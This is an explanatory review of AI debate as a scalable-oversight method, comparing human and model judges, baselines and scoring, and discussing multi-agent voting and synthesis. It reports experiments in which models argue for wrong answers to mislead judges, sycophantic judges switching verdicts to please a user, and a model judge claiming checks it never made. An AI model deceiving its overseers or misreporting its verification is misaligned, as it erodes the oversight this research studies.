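# People as judges of debates between AI models: when they decide better than automated judges, and when fluent argument misleads them

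## Who argues, who decides and how verdicts are scored

AI debate is a way to get a verdict on a question that the person in charge cannot settle alone. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or another model, reads the arguments and decides which answer to accept. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a method of training AI systems on tasks too complicated for a human to judge directly. Researchers have since tested both people and models as judges, mostly on questions with a known right answer, so they can count how often the judge is right.

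In an invented example, two models debate why a town closed its footbridge in 1974. One argues that a flood damaged it, the other that the council ran out of money. Both models have the council's records, which the judge has never seen. In the first round, the flood side quotes an engineer who found in March that the eastern pier was undermined. Its opponent quotes the January minutes, which record that the council cut the bridge's maintenance budget to nothing. In the second round, the flood side quotes the February minutes, which show that the council restored the money. Its opponent replies that the engineer thought the pier could be repaired, and that a council with funds would have repaired it. The judge notices that this reply assumes the shortage that the February minutes contradict, and chooses the flood with 80% confidence.

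The two models are called debaters, and the arrangement is called a debate. If the experimenter removes the model that argued for the flood, the arrangement becomes a consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge may question it. The consultant has no reason to bring up the February minute, and the judge does not know that it exists, so the judge can only uncover it by asking the right question through luck or persistence.

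*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as the comparison for debate. The experimenter assigns the consultant the right answer in half the cases and the wrong answer in the rest, without telling the judge which. Judges in the study found consultancies with human consultants considerably harder than debates, partly because they could not tell whether the consultant was lying outright. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The error rate differs, though, because few people would keep consulting a model that was wrong half the time.

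In open consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it would have picked itself. In double consultancy, two models argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's text. Comparing double consultancy with debate therefore isolates what rebuttal adds to hearing both sides. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses double consultancy as a baseline for this purpose.

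### Why supervisors want such verdicts

Developers shape today's models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces what they rate highly. The method works when the raters can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no rater could reliably check for safety or for fidelity to the instructions. Scalable oversight is the search for supervision that still works in such cases.

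Debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In their clearest example, one debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and the judge cannot count them. Alice must also say how many fall in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these figures is false too, and her opponent, Bob, points to a false one. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way. After about thirty divisions, the dispute is down to a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. The judge can therefore expose a false total with only some addition and one check.

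Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can only check a proposed solution, with no opponent to attack it, can supervise answers to problems in the class NP. The same judge, watching two perfect debaters, can supervise answers to any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and also includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. They present this as an analogy. The proof treats the judge as a fixed algorithm, so it does not account for a person getting bored or being swayed by good prose.

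Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, observed that the 2018 framework needed an honest debater able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest debater who uses exponentially many. Such guarantees still cover only certain kinds of problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves its protocol correct for "sufficiently stable" problems, the same class that an earlier protocol handled.

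None of this establishes that a human reader will catch the lie about the footbridge. Irving and colleagues say that whether their claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question, so experiments have to test it. Those experiments also depart from the theory. Their judges usually weigh a whole transcript, whereas the 2018 scheme narrows the dispute to one checkable point, and most of the experiments prompt ordinary models to argue without training them to win. Developers have tuned those models to be honest, which may make them poor liars and make the claim look safer than it is. Michael and colleagues, whose strongest debaters were people, similarly caution that their judges' high accuracy may be partly due to mistakes by the dishonest side.

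### Choosing an answer and writing a synthesis

The judge of the footbridge debate had to choose between two answers, one of which was right. Nearly all the experimental evidence comes from choices of this kind. A local historian with the same records would probably write instead that the flood closed the bridge, that the budget quarrel explains why the pier was already weak, and that the records leave the council's motives in April unclear. A judge who is good at choosing between answers may or may not be good at writing a synthesis like this.

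Debate in its original form is a poor source of material for a synthesis. In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues use the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The exchange follows this one line of argument to its end and never covers the beaches, the weather or Hawaii. A debater who switches to a new argument concedes the old one and loses. Following a single line lets a short debate stand in for an enormous tree of possible arguments, but the transcript does not contain the whole tree. The proposal does allow long answers, such as a 100-page summary of the effects of quantitative easing, but the debaters reveal only small parts of their rival documents and the judge only names a winner.

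A synthesis is also harder to score than a choice, which can be marked against an answer key, because it can be accurate in each sentence and still mislead as a whole or leave out the one argument that mattered. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, points out that the debate tests had clearly right and wrong answers, which many real questions lack.

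Other researchers use "debate" differently, to mean several copies of a model discussing a question until they agree, with no judge. This is a form of automated synthesis, in which a conclusion comes out of a set of arguments without any person deciding.

### What the debaters have that the judge lacks

A judge needs debaters only if they can do something the judge cannot, and experimenters create that gap in two ways. Under information asymmetry, the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot, such as the council records. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about short stories that the judge could not read. Under capability asymmetry, nothing is hidden from the judge, but the debaters are more able. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro,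 Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the judges were lay people or weaker models.

Hiding a text from the judge makes an experiment easier to control, because the judge has to rely on the debaters and the experimenter knows exactly what information is missing. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) object in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this setup is artificial, because future systems will probably exceed people in reasoning and knowledge, and handing over a document can't close that gap. Capability asymmetry is closer to the real problem but harder to control. Carro and colleagues infer the gap between their models from benchmark rankings and acknowledge that the measure is limited. Their judges also have their own knowledge and beliefs, and may ignore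 the transcript altogether.

How much debate helps a judge depends on what advantage the debaters have over the judge. When Kenton and colleagues hid an article from model judges, debate generally made the judges more accurate than they were unaided, except for the weakest ones. On tasks with no hidden article, the benefit was small or absent. Success with hidden text is therefore not evidence that people can supervise models more able than themselves.

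### Baselines

A judge who reaches 76% accuracy after reading debates may have learned a lot from them or nothing. Comparing that figure with the naive baseline, the judge's accuracy when given only the question and candidate answers, shows how much the debates helped. A high baseline can mean that the judge was able to guess the answers or, if the judge is a model, that it had already seen the questions in training. The model judge of Khan and colleagues had a baseline of 48%, about what random guessing would give, so almost all of its accuracy above that came from the debate.

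Asking judges for an answer before the debate can also reveal a loss of accuracy. In one test by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 85% of claims correctly before reading debates and 79% afterward, though the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .068). Carro and colleagues took this baseline from the same judges who later read the debates, and arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the general topic. With such judges, the baseline can be well below 50%.

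The expert baseline, at the other end, is the accuracy of a judge who has the hidden source. It was 92.5% for the model judge in the story experiment. A protocol that brought a judge without the source close to this accuracy would make up for nearly everything the judge was missing. If an experiment has no hidden source, this baseline can't be measured, and the experimenter has to find another upper limit or do without one.

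The deference baseline is the accuracy obtained by always accepting the model's own answer. Experiments omit it more often than the other two baselines, although it may matter most when deciding whether to use a judge. When Kenton and colleagues let their strongest model choose which side to argue, it chose correctly on 88% of questions about an article, 84% of text questions with no article and 71% of questions that involved images. On text questions with no article, a person who judged with 80% accuracy would therefore do worse than someone who always accepted the model's answer.

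In assigned consultancy, by contrast, a judge who always defers to the consultant is right exactly 50% of the time, because the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer in half the cases. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes consultancy as liable to induce automation bias, the habit of going along with a machine. Quanta Magazine compared the story experiment's 76% with 54% in "debate-free tests", but the 54% was the accuracy under consultancy, where a model argued at length for one side. The judge who read no arguments scored 48%.

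### Accuracy, confidence and the gap recovered

Accuracy ignores how confident the judge was, which matters to anyone who has to act on the verdict. In many experiments, judges therefore also state the probability that their chosen answer is right. These probabilities are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the chosen answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), averaged over all verdicts. Lower scores are better. A verdict given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, and a judge who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

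Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score at the US Weather Bureau for forecasts of rain. He summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the figures above. He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating anything other than their honest belief. On the 0-to-1 scale used above, a judge who is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence receives an average penalty of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). If the same judge states 90%, the average penalty rises to 0.25, the same as for answering 50% to every question.

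Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. Of the verdicts that a well-calibrated judge gives at 80% confidence, four in five are correct. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how informative the judge's confidence is. A judge who says 50% every time and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but useless, and Brier noted that the most useful forecasts tend to be near 0% or 100%. Khan and colleagues read the lower Brier scores of their human judges under debate as a sign of better calibration. But those judges were also right more often, which can also lower the score, so the score alone doesn't show that calibration improved. A plot of confidence against accuracy is more direct evidence.

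A supervisor can use judges' confidence to set doubtful verdicts aside. Selective accuracy is the accuracy of the verdicts that remain. When Khan and colleagues dropped human verdicts below 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those, compared with 88% overall. Selective accuracy must be reported with the share of questions kept, because almost any judge can score well on a handful of easy questions. These figures imply that the judges were right on roughly 77% of the discarded questions, which someone would still have to decide by other means.

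Performance gap recovered combines a result with its naive and expert baselines. Burns and colleagues devised it for a different purpose, to measure how much of a strong model's ability survives when a weak model supplies its training labels. Khan and colleagues adapted it to judges:

(protocol accuracy − naive accuracy) / (expert accuracy − naive accuracy)

A score of 0 means the protocol added nothing, and 1 means the judge did as well as one with the source. In the story experiment, the model judge scored (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 0.62 under debate and about 0.13 under consultancy, where its accuracy was 54%. The score is negative if misleading arguments push a judge's accuracy below the naive baseline.

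The ratio depends heavily on the ceiling, which is the accuracy of people who have the story in front of them. Khan and colleagues did not measure this themselves and used a figure of 89% from the makers of the question set. The human judges in the same experiment scored 60% without arguments and 88% with debate, so they recovered 0.97 of the gap between 60% and 89%. But Khan and colleagues regarded 89% as a lower bound, because they had kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. If the true ceiling were 100%, the same verdicts would have recovered 0.70 of the gap.

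## How models turn a set of arguments into a conclusion

Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand hours of people's time to collect human verdicts. Kenton and colleagues used models in place of human judges and covered nine tasks with about five million model calls. Cost and speed are the main reasons to let a model decide, even though people judged the story debates more accurately than models did.

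A developer who wants to reach a conclusion without human judges has three options. In the footbridge case, a model judge could read the transcript and answer that the flood closed the bridge. Several models could each propose a cause, read one another's reasons and vote. Or a single model could read all the arguments and write a paragraph on how the flood and the budget quarrel fit together. Only the third option produces a synthesis, and research on the first two deals almost entirely with choices between answers.

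### A model as the judge

The experimenter gives the model the question, the candidate answers and the debate transcript, and tells it to choose an answer. The model replies in text, sometimes after reasoning at length, and a short program finds the chosen answer in the reply. Khan and colleagues also measured the model's confidence in each verdict by comparing the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as its answer.

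The judges, GPT-4-Turbo and other models of that period, made several kinds of systematic error, including a preference for long arguments. When the researchers told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, the debaters' ratings rose with the word count. In an earlier test, debaters won more often after revising their arguments in response to criticism. The revised arguments were also longer, so the researchers could not tell whether they were any better.

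Some judges also changed their verdict when the experimenters swapped answers A and B but kept the arguments the same. Khan and colleagues expected judges to be about 50% confident in these cases. Confidence was lower on average, but GPT-4-Turbo remained more than 98% confident in a quarter of them.

GPT-4-Turbo was also generally overconfident, while human judges were underconfident on the same transcripts. Setting aside its less confident verdicts therefore still left many errors, especially in consultancy. A tool marked quotations as verified only if they matched the story word for word, and the prompt told the model judges to rely on verified quotations alone. They still sometimes gave weight to unverified quotations, which a debater could have made up.

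Newer judges have some of these faults to a lesser degree. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight models released since then on picking the better of two replies to a request. On 419 pairs built to mislead judges, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the replies. The MiniMax models, which were more accurate, changed 12% to 15%. The researchers also measured how far adding the same harmless padding to replies swayed each judge. This bias was 0.55 for the smallest model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

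Replacing a judge with its successor did not reliably help. None of the MiniMax releases differed significantly from the one before it, and the most accurate judge changed from one set of questions to the next. The audit is limited as evidence about debate because its main tests did not use debate transcripts, it did not measure calibration, and it included no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It also does not show whether the newest judges are still overconfident or still trust unverified quotations.

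### Agreement with human raters

Part of the audit counted a judge as right when it agreed with people's preferences between chatbot replies. A benchmark of debate speeches shows that a judge can do well on such a test without being good at finding the truth. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models 631 speeches on controversial topics. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was "a good opening speech to support the topic." Some models agreed with individual raters as well as the raters agreed with one another.

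The researchers did not ask the raters whether the speeches were true. One topic was "We should further exploit genetic engineering", a proposal with no correct answer to check against, so good speeches for and against it could both deserve a 5. Common themes in one model's written reasons for its scores included coherence, relevance and persuasiveness. A model could match the human raters perfectly and still pick the wrong side of the footbridge debate if that side argued better. If people rate well-written falsehoods highly, a model that imitates their ratings more closely will be a worse judge of fact.

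In the same study, five of the best model judges all rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters. Sternlicht and colleagues had no human ratings of the GPT-4.1 speeches, so people may not share that preference. But a judge that favors polished speeches is a poor safeguard when models write the arguments on both sides.

### When the better advocate wins

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do what a court needs of a judge, which is to listen to argument without simply rewarding the better lawyer. They chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models of varying ability wrote arguments for both sides. For each trial, the researchers randomly drew a case and one argument for each party, with the two arguments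 always written by different models. They asked model judges to decide the case, using 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

The stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of trials on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the strongest won between 63% and just over 90%. Sides were assigned at random, so each advocate would have won about half the time if the quality of advocacy had not affected the judge.

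These figures do not show how often the judges were wrong, because experts had disagreed about every case. The effect is also not entirely a fault, since an advocate may deserve to win by raising a good point that the other missed. To separate good points from good presentation, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments made in the real case. If the weaker advocates had been losing for lack of good points, the summary should have closed much of the gap. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. That points toward presentation as the cause, although further tests suggested that legal substance also played some part.

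Two law graduates compared some of the same arguments. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it lowest. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments are an unreliable standard. Still, the model judges may have been responding to features that trained readers did not value.

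Resistance to good advocates can also be a sign of poor judgment. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the judge least affected by advocacy. When the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, it changed its verdict in 58% of trials, compared with about half expected from a coin toss and 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In another test, each judge decided a case without arguments and then read an argument for the opposite result. GPT-5-nano switched sides in 82% of those trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 10%. GPT-5-nano was easy to persuade but apparently could not tell a strong argument from a weak one, so the effects of competing advocates canceled out.

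The way an opposing argument was presented made a large difference to some judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 11% of trials when it saw the facts and the opposing argument afresh, but in 55% when the same argument came as a user's reply to its earlier verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with its user. A debate largely avoids the problem because the judge hears two opposing parties instead of a single user. Consultancy, where a judge answers one persistent speaker, may be more prone to it.

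Keeping a human judge in charge does not remove the concern. In *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle told Legal Futures that a model used for research and case analysis still shapes the decisions people make, particularly when they are short of time.

### When debate helps a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues found that debate helps mainly when an article is hidden from the judge, but the judges differed widely. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides before four of the judges, who each chose between two answers.

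| Judge | Article hidden from judge | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than unaided | Worse than unaided |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | A little better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse than unaided |

All four judges did best when they could read the article. For the tests where nothing was hidden from the judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit from the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging a model no more able than itself. Extra rounds did not help, and asking the judge to reason step by step before answering made no difference or lowered its accuracy. The researchers suspect that models have had little training in judging debates compared with answering questions directly.

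The benefit of an opponent was clearer when the strong model chose which answer to defend. If it chose wrongly, judges caught the mistake much more often in a debate than when they heard that model alone. But opponents also talked judges out of some right answers. Such a judge is therefore most useful when the strong model is often wrong, and can do harm when that model is nearly always right.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied what a weaker judge needs to benefit from debate when nothing is hidden from it. In their protocol, a strong model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether the solution is right and argues for that verdict. Unlike a debater with an assigned side, the critic may agree with the first copy. The judge, a weaker model,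 sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and marks the solution right or wrong. The researchers compared this protocol with open consultancy, which has no critic.

Judges were scored by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for "wrong" verdicts combines the share of those verdicts that are correct with the share of wrong solutions the judge catches. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for "right" verdicts, so a judge who approves everything scores badly even if most solutions are right. The critic raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, and judges accepted fewer wrong solutions in all three. It made no significant difference in the other two pairings. One of the gains shrank from 14 points to 7 under a simpler prompt.

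Elasky and colleagues identify two requirements. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, since otherwise the judge can't learn anything from it. In the two failed pairings, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The judge also has to check the critic's claims itself. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 82% of those from consultancies but only 31% of those from debates. The judges in the three successful pairings had done so in at least 91% of correct debate verdicts.

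Their informal account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes a case of each kind. In one, a program had to construct a tree (points joined in branches from a root) whose subtree sizes added up to a given number. The smallest possible total for a tree of three points is 5, but the program set the minimum at 3, so it wrongly treated 3 and 4 as possible. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge recalculated it, tried a total of 3 and rejected the program.

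In the failed case, a program gave the right result for every whole number from 1 up but the wrong one for 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge drew up a table of checks and wrote in the row for 0 that the program handled this case separately. The program did not, but the judge dismissed the objection with high confidence. To a person reading the verdict, the table would have looked like careful verification.

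Five pairings are too few to settle which requirement matters more, especially since whenever one was unmet, so was the other, and the three successful pairings were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues add that their test of critic against judge does not apply directly to debates with assigned sides. As Kenton and colleagues also found, further rounds added little. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming tasks, a second independent defense of the solution was not an effective substitute for the critic, so the gain there came from the criticism and not from the extra text.

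### Discussion followed by a vote

Several models can reach a conclusion without a judge. Each answers the question, reads the others' answers and reasons, and answers again. After a few rounds, a program counts the final answers. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate. The obvious alternative is to count the first answers without discussion.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared these methods using five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72%, the best form of discussion 74% and the plain vote 77%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. The vote's lead with Qwen comes almost entirely from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and the discussion 76%. On the other six sets, both methods averaged about 73%. Discussion therefore did better than asking one model once, but no better overall than counting independent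 answers.

Voting improves accuracy because independent errors tend to cancel out. If five voters choose between two answers and each is independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain.

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why discussion should add nothing more. They represent a model's belief as a weight on each possible answer, and every answer that the model hears adds 1 to the matching weight. Suppose a model has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then hears one answer from another copy with the same belief. There is a 60% chance that this answer is right, which would raise the model's belief in the right answer to 4/6. There is a 40% chance that it is wrong, which would lower the belief to 3/6.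 On average, the new belief is

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

which is where it started. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. Individual models change their minds, but the group gets no closer to the truth on average.

The argument depends on the assumption that models count answers and ignore the reasons behind them. A model that could recognize a good reason would move toward the truth more often than away from it. Choi and colleagues got better results from discussion when they changed the procedure to give correct answers more influence.

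Real discussions can also go worse than the theory predicts. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten copies of a small model discuss difficult questions. Discussion was never more accurate than self-correction, in which each copy revised its own answer alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text. Models adopted the majority's answer without good reason, and other models' explanations sometimes disrupted correct reasoning. In the worst set-up, the share of questions that at least one copy answered correctly was 32 percentage points higher than the share the final vote got right.

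Mixed teams are more promising because different models may make different mistakes. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared three small models discussing for three rounds with nine separate answers from one model, which used a similar amount of computation. The discussion had no advantage over a vote among the nine answers, but it corrected more errors than it introduced. Mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical models. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for discussion over voting, with many gains and losses canceling out.

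Reported gains are hard to interpret if the baseline is too weak. *PACE* (2026) reexamined an earlier study in which a mixture of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B did better in discussion than the two models' single answers did on average. The results table for this mixture gives no score for a vote among repeated answers, so we cannot tell whether the discussion helped or whether several answers were just better than one.

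Software faults can also produce false gains. Yang and colleagues let pairs of judges discuss which of two replies was better, and the weakest judge's final accuracy rose by about 30 points when it had a much stronger partner. But the program recorded "A" whenever it could not read a judge's first verdict, and the researchers had not kept the judges' original responses, so they could not tell how much of the rise came from discussion and how much from these substitutions.

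*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) explains the theoretical objection by arguing that models starting from the same material cannot create new information about the answer by talking to one another. It therefore gives each forecasting model different evidence. This argument is consistent with the critics' success in the programming tasks, where the judge also had the whole problem in front of it. The stronger critic could work out something from the problem that the judge had missed, and the judge could then confirm it. If identical models have all missed the same thing, none of them can point it out to the others.

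### A model that writes the combined answer

In a written synthesis, the model receives a set of arguments or opinions and writes new text rather than choosing from a fixed list of answers. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, Science, 2024) is the best-known comparison of a model with people at this task. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. A model drafted statements meant to express the group's common ground and revised them after members criticized them. Human mediators wrote statements from the same kind of material. Participants tended to prefer the model's statements, and outside raters rated them clearer and fairer.

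This test measured preference, and the researchers had trained the system to write statements that group members would endorse. That goal is sensible for a group trying to find common ground, but it can lead to the wrong answer on a question of fact. Townspeople who remember both the flood and the budget quarrel might all endorse a statement that blames the two equally, whatever the council records show. Endorsement also doesn't show whether a statement leaves out an awkward fact that nobody in the group knew.

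Merging several responses can produce something less appealing than the best of them. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) compared three procedures for reaching a consensus among models with a simpler one that selects the best single response. Over 270 questions, the selected response had a win rate of 82.5%, against 13.8% for the best consensus procedure. A win rate measures how often a response is preferred, so it doesn't show how many true claims the response contains.

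To check whether a synthesis is faithful, someone has to trace individual facts from the source material into the final text. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tracks separate factual claims and viewpoints through discussions among models. The models came to agree while losing some of both. Scoring only the final answer would miss this loss, because a group can reach an acceptable conclusion after dropping the evidence and objections a reader would need to question it. In the footbridge case, a model might correctly name the flood but leave out the engineer's view that the pier could be repaired.

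A fair comparison between people and models would give both the same arguments and then check what each kept, distorted or left out. Forecasting offers a simpler test, because both can combine the same arguments into a probability, which can be scored once the outcome is known. The scores would measure how well they weigh evidence, but not whether they can explain it faithfully.

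## People and models compared when the debaters hold evidence the judge cannot see

A reading-comprehension experiment by Khan and colleagues provides the clearest comparison of people and models as judges. Three earlier experiments used only people as judges, and two of them found that arguments did not help. All four drew on QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The researchers cut each question down to two answers, the right one and a tempting wrong one, so the results do not show how well anyone would write a synthesis.

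### Arguments that did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for one answer to each question. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short extracts from the story. When a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, so writers had good reason to mislead.

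The judges were 194 crowd workers, who could look at the whole story for only 90 seconds. They had either the story alone, the story with extracts, or the story with both extracts and arguments. On the roughly half of questions whose wrong answers tempted the most people, judges were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% with the extracts and 72% with the arguments added. On the other questions too, the extracts helped and the arguments added nothing further.

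In a survey of 91 of the workers, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them, some after finding them misleading. Workers who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who reported ignoring them.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither writer had replied to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by adding a rebuttal to each argument. They also improved the judging conditions by selecting the best 16 of 32 candidates, allowing five minutes for each verdict and letting judges abstain.

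With arguments and rebuttals, the judges chose the right answer 72% of the time and the wrong one 21% of the time, and otherwise abstained. With only the story and the extracts, they were right 75% of the time and wrong about 17% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. The researchers then changed the scoring so that judges would do best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Judges abstained more often, but arguments still made no difference. Judges were right 65% of the time and wrong 13% of the time with arguments, compared with 67% and 14% without them. Poor writing does not seem to be the explanation, because two raters gave a sample of the arguments an average score of more than 7 out of 10 and rated those for the right answer higher.

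### Hiding the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges, who saw only the passages of it that the debaters chose to quote. The software highlighted these quotes so that judges knew they were genuine. Judges had almost nothing to go on before the debate began, and in 91% of debates they started with a confidence between 45% and 55%.

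The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with long experience of Jewish legal argument. The two debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's and then took turns. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and could question the debaters. The judge then decided whether to accept a small penalty for another round.

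When people debated, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04), even though the debates were shorter (2.7 rounds on average instead of 4) and revealed less of the story (3.5% instead of 5.8%). Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant has to support everything with quotations.

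Debate brought no such benefit when GPT-4 argued. Judges were right in 78% of 87 GPT-4 debates and 80% of 76 GPT-4 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted the story far less than people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also worse at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, compared with 60% when a person did.

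One weakness of these comparisons is that the mix of participants differed between conditions, because the researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they started collecting debates, and model debaters in July. The GPT-4 samples are also small, so the margin of error on the difference between its debates and its consultancies is about 12 points either way. That is only slightly more than ten points, but it means a ten-point advantage for debate, like the one found with human debaters, could have gone undetected.

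### Models as debaters, people and models as judges

Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judges and used models for all the debaters. They recruited 30 human judges through an annotation company, trained them, and kept 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and the quality of their written explanations. They avoided selecting judges by accuracy because that would have required an answer key, which a supervisor facing a hard question would not have.

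The judges worked through practice batches for five weeks while the researchers adjusted the set-up. In the four-week test that followed, they gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, each about a different story, and received no feedback. GPT-4-Turbo played every debater and consultant. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds and had the same 900-word limit, so neither format could do better simply by giving the judge more to read.

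GPT-4-Turbo also served as a judge on the human test questions. The accuracies were:

| What the judge read | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they could question the models (p = 0.048) and when they could not (p = 0.001). Their 60% baseline is less reliable because it comes from a separate experiment, with 480 verdicts on 24 other questions that may have been easier or harder to guess.

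If we take the baselines at face value, debate added 28 percentage points to the accuracy of both people and the model. People were 12 points ahead of the model both before and after reading the debates, so we can't conclude from the table alone that they made better use of the arguments. They may have been better at guessing from the wording of the questions and answers. However, each further point is harder to gain as accuracy approaches its ceiling, and people finished with half as many errors as the model.

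People's advantage is clearer in consultancy, where the judge hears from a single advocate who might be lying. Their accuracy rose by 18 points, and GPT-4-Turbo's by only 6. People were much harder to fool than the model, which scored little better than the 50% a judge would get by believing every consultant.

### Why the result changed

Debate began to help most likely because the researchers hid the story from the judges. In the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, even judges who saw no arguments had five minutes with the story and extracts chosen by both sides, and they were right about three-quarters of the time. The later judges could get evidence only from the debaters, so there was more room for improvement and they could not ignore the transcript.

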